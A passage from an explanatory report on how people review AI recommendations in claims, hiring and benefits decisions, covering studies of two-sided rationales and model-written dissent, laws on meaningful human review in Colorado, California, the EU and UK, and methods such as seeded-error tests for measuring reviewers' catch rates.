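At 90% accuracy k must be above about 5.7, and at 98% above about 31. A benefits office that considers a wrongful denial ten times as bad as a wrongful payment would therefore choose two-sided text for the 90% accurate model and one-sided text for the 98% accurate model. These thresholds are only rough because the acceptance rates used to calculate them are uncertain.

The sums also assume that reviewers reject any recommendation they doubt, as participants with nothing to consult did, but a claims handler can open the file and check. Suppose that the model is right 90% of the time, that the two-sided text makes handlers doubt 74 more recommendations in every 1,000 (the 11 and the 63 in the table), and that a four-minute check always reveals the truth. For every 1,000 recommendations, handlers would then spend about five more hours checking, catch 11 more errors and reject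 no more correct recommendations than before. Whether two-sided text is worthwhile may depend more on whether handlers have those five hours than on how the text is written.

### Evidence without a recommendation

In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) tested whether people do better with evidence on both sides and no recommendation. In the study, 375 participants in Germany estimated how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income. They had 20 facts about each person, such as age, education and part-time work, and earned up to £6 extra for accurate estimates. The AI was a simple statistical model, and GPT-4o turned the factors behind the model's estimates into arguments for and against.

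Kornowicz scored the estimates by their average squared error, so lower is better and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. People who could open the evidence by clicking buttons scored 0.230, the worst of the five groups. People with no help scored 0.200, and those who saw only the AI's estimate scored 0.173. The differences could all be due to chance (p = .154), so there is no sign that evaluative AI helped, but the experiment does not establish that it did harm.

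One group saw the AI's estimate together with the evidence on both sides, which is close to a two-sided rationale. This group scored 0.201 and took 57 seconds per person, compared with 41 seconds for people who saw only the estimate. But the evidence listed factors the model had already used, so, unlike the case for paying in the water claim, it could not reveal anything the model had missed.

Kornowicz also describes a 2024 experiment by Le and colleagues that had a better result. People classifying house prices made better decisions, and took no longer, when they were given evidence for several options and no recommendation. Some of that evidence was on the screen from the start. In Kornowicz's experiment, people had to request evidence, and only 57 of the 91 who could do so opened it in all four rounds.

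Miller meant evaluative AI for fairly important decisions that come up rarely, unlike those in a queue of forty claims a day. Evaluative AI may also suit weaker models. *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared AI that recommends an answer, AI that analyses the options and AI that plays devil's advocate, and suggests that analysis may be the better choice when the AI performs poorly. This fits the calculation above, in which arguing a second side is worthwhile only if the first is often wrong.

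### Model-written dissent in groups

Researchers have tried using a language model to supply dissent when a panel makes a decision. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had groups of online participants predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years. An AI gave a prediction for each defendant. Its training data left out Black defendants with few earlier offences, and it was 66% accurate overall but only 48% accurate for that group.

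GPT-3.5 played devil's advocate, challenging the AI's prediction in some groups and the majority of the group in others. It either asked a few critical questions at the start or took part throughout and replied to what people said. Groups relied on the AI significantly more appropriately when the devil's advocate challenged the AI and took part throughout. Challenging the majority made no significant difference.

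This is the best evidence that a model's objections to an AI recommendation can help, but they helped mainly with the kinds of defendant that the AI's training data covered. They helped less where the AI was no better than chance and groups most needed a warning. Groups in the most successful version made the best decisions but gave the lowest ratings to their own decisions and teamwork, so a manager who asked staff whether to keep such a tool might well drop it.

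*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 138 groups of three chose among three candidates for a faculty post. Each member had some facts that the others lacked, so the group could identify the best candidate only by sharing them. All three members chose correctly in 32.6% of groups working alone and in 56.5% of groups helped by a language model.

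The model argued for an alternative when a group seemed to agree too quickly, but it also summarised the discussion and prompted quiet members to speak, and the experiment can't separate these effects. Participants also had no AI recommendation to accept or reject, and the model could not see the facts about the candidates. It may have helped by getting people to share what they knew, which would not work for a claims handler who has no colleagues to supply missing facts.

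Two Korean experiments assigned one member of each group a junior role and three members senior roles. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) had a model post a counterargument about every eight messages. The 48 participants were more satisfied with the discussion and its outcome, but their workload and how safe they felt to disagree did not change significantly.

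The later experiment, with 96 participants, also tested letting the junior member send objections privately to the model, which posted them as its own. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* that juniors then participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied. Groups still chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time. The tasks in both experiments had no correct answers, so the results don't show whether model-written dissent led to better decisions.

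### Objections to the method

Two columns of equal length could make two outcomes look equally likely, even when the evidence is lopsided. Participants in both experiments accepted fewer right answers, which gives this objection some support. An insurer could reduce the problem by allowing the model to report that it found nothing in the file to support payment. Readers in the fact-checking experiment used this kind of signal when they noticed that ChatGPT had failed to argue for its assigned side. But a model that had overlooked the invoice would also report that it found nothing, and the handler would approve the denial with more confidence than before.

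The model may also produce only a token counter-case. In one example from Palod and colleagues, the AI had solved a calculus problem correctly, and the case against its answer mostly listed possible slips, such as treating an even function as odd. That did little harm, because there was no error to find. But if a model wrongly recommended denying an insurance claim, a token counter-case might say only that the householder may dispute the cause of the damage. A handler could take this as proof that the alternative had been properly considered. Nobody seems to have measured whether token objections make reviewers more likely to accept wrong recommendations. An insurer can at least require each counter-case to cite a document. Before any handler sees the texts, it can also run the model on files with planted errors and count how often the counter-case names the decisive fact.

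A single model may also write both sides from the same misreading. If it mistook the corroded pipe for the leaking one, its case for paying will have to rest on something weaker. Using a second model helps only if that model reads the file differently, and it should probably not see the first model's rationale until it has read the file. Both models also need the right documents, because neither can mention the invoice without receiving it. In the fact-checking experiment, the ten passages contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of claims. ChatGPT's verdict was right 80.4% of the time when the evidence was complete and 67.6% when it was not.

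Reading time is easier to deal with, because the opposing argument can be short. At 250 words a minute, another 250 words per file would add 40 minutes to a day of forty files. At 29 words per file, the length of the case for paying the water claim, it would add about five minutes. A short text that names a document is also more likely than a page of argument to get the handler to open that document.

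Handlers may also learn to skip the second column. If a model is right 98% of the time, 49 out of 50 counter-cases support the wrong outcome, so handlers have good reason to ignore them but will then miss the one that is right. Over a third of the people with buttons in Kornowicz's experiment skipped some of the evidence within four rounds, even with a bonus for accuracy. An insurer could show the counter-case only when a second model rates it as strong, which would give handlers more reason to read it. The filter would then determine which errors handlers have a chance to catch, so the insurer would have to test it with seeded errors too. The experiments were too short to show how quickly the habit forms, since people judged only eight answers in one and 20 claims in the other.

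### Hiring, lending, claims and public administration

No published trial appears to have given professional reviewers in any of these fields a recommendation with a model-written case on each side. The faculty-hiring experiment did not include a recommendation. The reoffending experiment concerned a public decision, but its participants were groups of online workers. The two direct comparisons of one-sided and two-sided text used trivia and exam problems. Errors were frequent, and readers had no documents to consult.

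A trial in a claims office could use closed files with known outcomes and change the recommendation to a wrong one in perhaps one file in twenty. Some handlers would get one-sided rationales and others two-sided ones. A third group should get one-sided rationales lengthened to match the two-sided ones, because the exam experiment gave two-sided readers up to twice as much text, so length may have affected its results. The researchers would need to record which documents handlers opened and run the trial for several weeks so that handlers had time to start ignoring the counter-case.

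## Legal tests of human review, and how to measure it

Laws on automated decisions increasingly depend on whether a person really reviewed the case. In some places, genuine review exempts a system from the rules, and in others, a rejected applicant can demand it. These laws describe the reviewer's powers and knowledge in some detail, but none sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

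### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education, health care, insurance claims and public benefits. Its duties apply when the output of an automated system "materially influences" a decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. An organisation that uses such a system must tell people so. If the decision goes against them, the organisation must also describe the system's role within 30 days and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable.

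The state's attorney general adopted rules on November 19, 2026 that make it harder for an employer to avoid these duties by arguing that its recruiters make up their own minds. According to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), the state presumes material influence if the system produced a score, ranking or recommendation about a person and the employer looked at it before or during the decision.

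The employer can rebut the presumption by showing that whoever made the decision independently reviewed substantial information other than the system's output, and had the authority, the expertise and "the time reasonably necessary" to do so. In the rules' example, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. The employer cannot rebut it if the manager hired the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

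The claims handler who approved the water-claim denial in half a minute would fail this test, because they opened only the recommendation and its rationale. An insurer with better-prepared handlers might pass, but it would need records to prove it.

It is unclear when any of this will matter in practice. Staney notes that the adopted rules were not yet final in early December, that only the attorney general can enforce the law, and that organisations get 60 days to correct a violation. A court order has suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. According to the National Law Review, the court granted that stay in April 2026, when the challenge concerned Colorado's earlier AI law.

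Businesses objected to the presumption while the rules were in draft. The October version applied only if the decision also matched the output. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued for the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as an accurate tool would fall under the presumption, so in Crenshaw's view the rule "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it".

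Crenshaw is right that agreement does not prove influence. But a presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence, and only the employer has the files, the logs and access to the recruiter. In the adopted version, seeing the output is enough to trigger the presumption, and a decision that went against the output is evidence for the employer. That evidence will seldom help in the cases that matter most, because a handler who denies a claim after the model recommends denial has not gone against the output.

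Under one of two standards in the August draft, an employer could instead have shown that the decision-maker recorded a judgement before seeing the output, according to the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins. The department chose the other standard, which depends on how large a part the output played compared with the other information, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). Deciding first did little to improve accuracy in trials, but it is good evidence of independence, because output that the reviewer has not yet seen cannot influence their judgement.

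### A second look after a refusal

Colorado's law defines "meaningful human review" only for cases where someone who received an unfavourable decision asks for a person to reconsider it. The reviewer needs authority to change the decision and training to conduct the review, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not "default to the system output". The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the system's limitations and the main factors behind its output.

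Staney reports that the adopted rules bar AI from assisting in this review. The organisation has 10 days to confirm a request and 45 days to complete the review. In the water claim, a person would have to examine the primary evidence, including the plumber's invoice, without a new model-written argument to rely on. But this would happen only if the householder asked for a review, and Cigna expected few of its patients to appeal.

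The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) had more detail on the reviewer. It proposed that the reviewer should, where feasible, be someone who neither made the original decision nor worked under the person who did. It would also bar managers from steering the reviewer and require the organisation to prevent retaliation. These rules would address the kind of pressure that naviHealth's employees described.

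The same draft also allowed a much less thorough review. In one example, a shop refuses a customer a store credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked as intended and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and may then confirm the refusal without examining the underlying evidence. This review would not catch an error in the customer's credit history, so the customer would have to find it and ask for a correction.

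### California, the European Union and the United Kingdom

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on January 1, 2027, but human involvement has a different legal effect there. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*, the rules cover only systems that make significant decisions without human involvement. A person counts as involved if they know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it and any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis. A business that meets this test falls outside the rules, so businesses have a reason to describe their review as favourably as they can.

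Similarly, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. In guidance on the article, European data protection regulators warned that a "token gesture" of human involvement does not count. They expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data.

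The Court of Justice of the European Union extended the article's reach in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after a poor score from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the applicant would have no effective protection, because the agency would have no duty to explain the score and the lender usually can't explain it.

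The ruling matters for any lender that buys recommendations from a vendor, because having a loan officer at the end of the process does not necessarily make the decision a human one. It does not settle how to prove that a lender draws strongly on a score. The German court that referred the case had observed that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. This suggests strong reliance, but careful lenders would also refuse most applicants with poor scores if the scores were accurate.

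The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and use high-risk systems, whether a person or the system makes the final decision. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations, interpret their output correctly, and disregard or override it. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, especially when a system gives recommendations. Under Article 26, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

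These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not household claims like the one for water damage.

The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new provisions have applied since February 2026. Under them, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about which cases qualify. The Act does not otherwise specify what powers or knowledge a reviewer must have.

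| Legal test | Authority | Information | Time | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, to rebut the presumption | To conduct an independent review | Substantial information besides the output | Time reasonably necessary | Subject-matter expertise |
| Colorado, review after a refusal (statute) | To approve, modify or override | Primary evidence, the system's limitations and main factors | Not listed | Training in the review |
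| California | To make or change the decision | The output and other relevant information | Not listed | Ability to interpret and use the output |
| EU AI Act | To disregard or override the output | The system's capacities and limitations | Not listed | Competence and training |
| GDPR Article 22 (regulators' guidance) | To change the decision | All relevant data | Not listed | Competence |
| UK Act | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

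Nearly every row includes authority and competence, but only Colorado's presumption mentions time. This is a serious gap, given how review has worked in practice. Cigna's doctors presumably had the authority and medical training to reject a denial, but they signed denials too quickly to use either.

### Whether the law treats a rationale as a risk

None of these texts names persuasive explanations as a hazard. The AI Act comes closest by mentioning over-reliance on recommendations, but it requires only that reviewers can remain aware of this tendency. An employer might claim to meet that requirement with a slide in a training course. Physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training still did much worse when a language model's advice contained errors.

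Elsewhere, the law treats explanations as a safeguard. In Colorado, reviewers must be able to understand the main factors behind an output. Under the AI Act, overseers should use whatever tools are available for interpreting it. An organisation may be tempted to meet both requirements with a paragraph written by the model, but that paragraph may not give the real factors, and the reviewer cannot tell from the screen whether it does.

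A further difficulty is that Colorado's law does not cover tools used solely to summarise, organise, draft or present information for human review of administrative processing. If the insurer dropped the recommendation and had a model write only a neutral-sounding summary, in which the plumber "noted corrosion" and the staining "fits long exposure to damp", the handler would probably still deny the claim.

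Whether that summary counts may depend on how regulators read the word "inference". Draft wording in the Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) defined an inference broadly enough to cover any opinion or characterisation by the system. On that reading, "fits long exposure to damp" is an inference and the exclusion should not apply. "The plumber noted corrosion" is only a fact from the file. Leaving out the rest of the invoice makes it misleading, but the law has no obvious way to deal with influence by omission.

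Colorado's August draft would require a reviewer, after a requested review, to give reasons specific to the evidence instead of reciting the system's general logic. The provision was aimed at reviewers who borrow the system's reasons. It would have caught older stock explanations such as "the application did not meet our risk criteria", but it does little against a language model, which can cite the photographs and the policy clause in every letter. The ban on AI assistance in the second review does more, because it removes the model's text from that stage.

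### Green's objection to oversight policies

In a 2022 critique, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people generally cannot do what the policies expect, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed tools. An agency that might otherwise have to abandon a controversial system can adopt it by promising that an official will check each case. When the system causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

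Green proposes instead that institutions justify the tool before they use it. The agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then examine the justification and reject it.

One reply is that human reviewers do more than catch errors. Legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argued in 2023 that reviewers can also slow a process down, take responsibility for it, or give the person affected somebody to talk to. A claimant may value a hearing with an official even if the official rarely changes the result. Removing the reviewer can also make things worse, as it did under Robodebt, which sent out demands that no official had examined.

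This reply is a good defence of keeping a person involved, but it doesn't answer Green's main point. A respectful hearing from an official is no reason to accept a tool that wrongly denies one claim in ten. If an agency relies on review as the safeguard against those errors, it should have to show that reviewers catch them.

Colorado's rules partly address this by requiring the employer to produce evidence that the review was independent. But that evidence concerns the process, such as what the manager read and how long the review took, and the employer needs it only after adopting the tool. Crenshaw worries that even this requirement removes the incentive to have people review decisions. It seems at least as likely to strengthen that incentive, because a well-documented review is one of the few ways to rebut the presumption.

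### Why an override rate proves little

The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change, is as ambiguous as an approval rate, though it is the figure an organisation is most likely to offer as proof of human review. A rate of 3% could come from reviewers who corrected every mistake of a very accurate model, or from reviewers who overturned 3% of recommendations at random and missed nearly every mistake.

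The override rate is more informative if an audit has estimated how often the model is wrong. Reviewers cannot catch more errors than they make overrides, so

catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ share of recommendations that are wrong.

If reviewers override 3% of the model's outputs and the model is wrong 10% of the time, the catch rate can be anywhere from zero to 30%. If the model is wrong 3% of the time or less, it could be anything up to 100%.

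Changes in the override rate are no easier to interpret. A fall from 6% to 3% might mean that the vendor improved the model or that the handlers grew tired. Setting a target would make the rate uninformative and could make decisions worse, since handlers could meet it by rejecting a few sound recommendations each week.

Under Colorado's August draft, a full reversal of the original decision "indicates that human review was meaningful". A reversal shows that the reviewer had the power to change the outcome and used it, but the reversal may be a mistake. The many reviews that confirm a decision also need some other test.

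An organisation can measure influence directly by hiding the recommendation on a random share of files and comparing reviewers' decisions with and without it. In the MIT Solve experiment, seeing GPT-4's recommendation without a rationale raised screeners' agreement with it by 19 percentage points. This comparison answers Crenshaw's objection about correlation for the group as a whole, though not for any single applicant. To tell whether the influence made decisions better or worse, the organisation also needs cases where it already knows the right answer.

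### A seeded-error test

Airports have long tested security staff by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The UK's data protection regulator has suggested a similar test, which it calls "mystery shopping", for people who review AI decisions. Reviewers are given misleading material that should lead them to disagree with the system. An insurer could test its claims handlers this way as follows.

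The insurer would begin with closed files whose correct outcome is known, for instance because an appeal settled it or two experienced handlers agreed on it without seeing any model output. For each file, the insurer would have the model recommend the wrong outcome and write a rationale for it in the usual style. The errors should resemble those that appeals and complaints have exposed, including omitted documents, invented facts and rules applied to the wrong circumstances. A careful handler must be able to find each error from the file, because catching it would otherwise be a matter of luck.

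Some of the planted errors should be wrongful payments. If all of them were wrongful denials, handlers who guessed this could score well by paying every doubtful claim. The insurer also needs a matching set of closed files with correct recommendations. Without these, it could not tell handlers who recognise errors from handlers who reject many recommendations, right or wrong.

Blinding is the hardest part. The insurer should tell handlers that it runs tests, because secret testing would damage trust and may break employment rules. It should not tell them which files are tests. Handlers could recognise a test file from an old date, an unfamiliar reference number or a customer's name they remember. The planted files should also be rare. If the model is normally wrong in one file in fifty, planting one more wrong file in every fifty would double the number of errors handlers see, which might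 already make them more alert.

To measure how the rationale affects handlers' decisions, the insurer would show it on a random half of the test files, both those with right recommendations and those with wrong ones, and show only the recommendation on the rest. The insurer would also need to leave the rationale off some ordinary files, or handlers could tell that a file without one was a test. The insurer could compare one-sided and two-sided rationales in the same way.

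The people in the files did not agree to take part, so no planted error should ever affect them. The insurer should put wrong recommendations only in copies of the files, never in live claims. It should change names and other identifying details in the copies and block the system from sending letters or payments. Handlers will need enough time for the extra files, or real claimants will wait longer. If preparing the test reveals that an old decision was wrong, the insurer should reopen it and pay what it owes.

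Handlers also need protection from being disciplined over their results. Each will see only a few planted errors, far too few to judge anyone's ability. The threat of discipline would also give handlers a reason to reject any file that looked odd, so the test would change the behaviour it was meant to measure.

### What 12 out of 40 can show

Suppose that ten handlers review 40 planted errors between them and catch 12. The observed catch rate is 12/40, or 30%. A different set of 40 files would probably have given a somewhat different figure, so the insurer should report a range. One standard formula, the Wilson score interval, uses the observed share x, the number of files n, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

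(x + z²/2n ± z√(x(1 − x)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With x = 0.3 and n = 40, the formula gives a range from about 18% to 45%. The range should probably be a little wider, because the formula treats the 40 judgements as independent and one careless handler could account for several of the misses.

If the model makes 20 wrong recommendations in every 1,000, a catch rate of 30% means that 14 of them take effect, or between about 11 and 16 over the whole range. Even with this rough result, an insurer that had told its regulator that handlers catch most errors would have to withdraw the claim, because the highest catch rate in the range is below 50%.

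The files with correct recommendations show whether handlers can tell right recommendations from wrong ones. If handlers also rejected 12 of 40 correct recommendations, they would have done no better than by rejecting files at random. If they rejected four, they would have accepted 90% of the correct recommendations and 70% of the wrong ones, so the review would have some value, though not much.

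Forty planted errors are too few to test the effect of the rationale. Suppose handlers caught four of the 20 errors that came with a rationale and eight of the 20 without one. The rationale appears to halve the catch rate, but a gap at least that large would arise about 30% of the time if the rationale had no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 40% to 20%, the insurer would need about 80 planted errors in each group. For a fall from 40% to 30%, it would need about 360 in each.

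A large office could reach these numbers. Ten handlers who each review forty files a day get through 400, so planting one error in every fifty files gives eight errors a day. At that rate, 40 errors would take a week, 160 would take a month, and 720 would take a little over four months. A small benefits office could not do this alone, but several offices that use the same system could pool their results.

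The biggest weakness is that planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than real ones. An insurer that wants a flattering result can plant crude mistakes, such as a claim form with the wrong customer's name. An outside auditor should therefore choose the errors, or at least compare them with mistakes found through appeals. The test also doesn't cover errors that no handler could find in the file, or bias that shows only across many files.

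No law sets a pass mark, and a single number would not suit every kind of decision. A catch rate of 30% might be acceptable for small overpayments that the insurer can correct later, but not for refusals of disability benefit. A good result would not be enough to rebut Colorado's presumption in a particular case, because it measures a team's usual performance, not how one handler treated one file. A bad result could hurt an organisation in a lawsuit, which may discourage organisations from testing. Regulators could reduce that problem by requiring all organisations to run the test.

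### Time and copied reasons

Organisations that do not plant errors have to rely on weaker signs of careful review. Colorado's August draft would have required a record of each requested review, with timestamps, the evidence available to the reviewer and a written justification. Timestamps can expose only very short reviews, and reviewers who know they are being timed can leave a file open while they do something else.

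A log of which documents the handler opened is better evidence. In the water claim, it would show that nobody opened the invoice. It can't show that a handler who opened the invoice read it, but an insurer could check whether handlers open the decisive document more often in files where the model turned out to be wrong.

Written justifications help measure human review mainly when they repeat the model's text. If most of a handler's reasons match the rationale nearly word for word, including its mistakes, the handler has probably not added much. Some copying is harmless, since a correct rationale may already state clearly the reason that the letter has to include. Original wording is even weaker evidence, because a handler can hide copying by asking another model to rephrase the text.

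A more telling check is whether the justification mentions a relevant fact that is in the file but not in the rationale. For example, a handler could not have taken "According to the invoice, the corroded pipe was disused" from the rationale for denying the water claim. An auditor could count such facts in a sample of decisions, although a handler who agrees with a complete and accurate rationale may have nothing to add.
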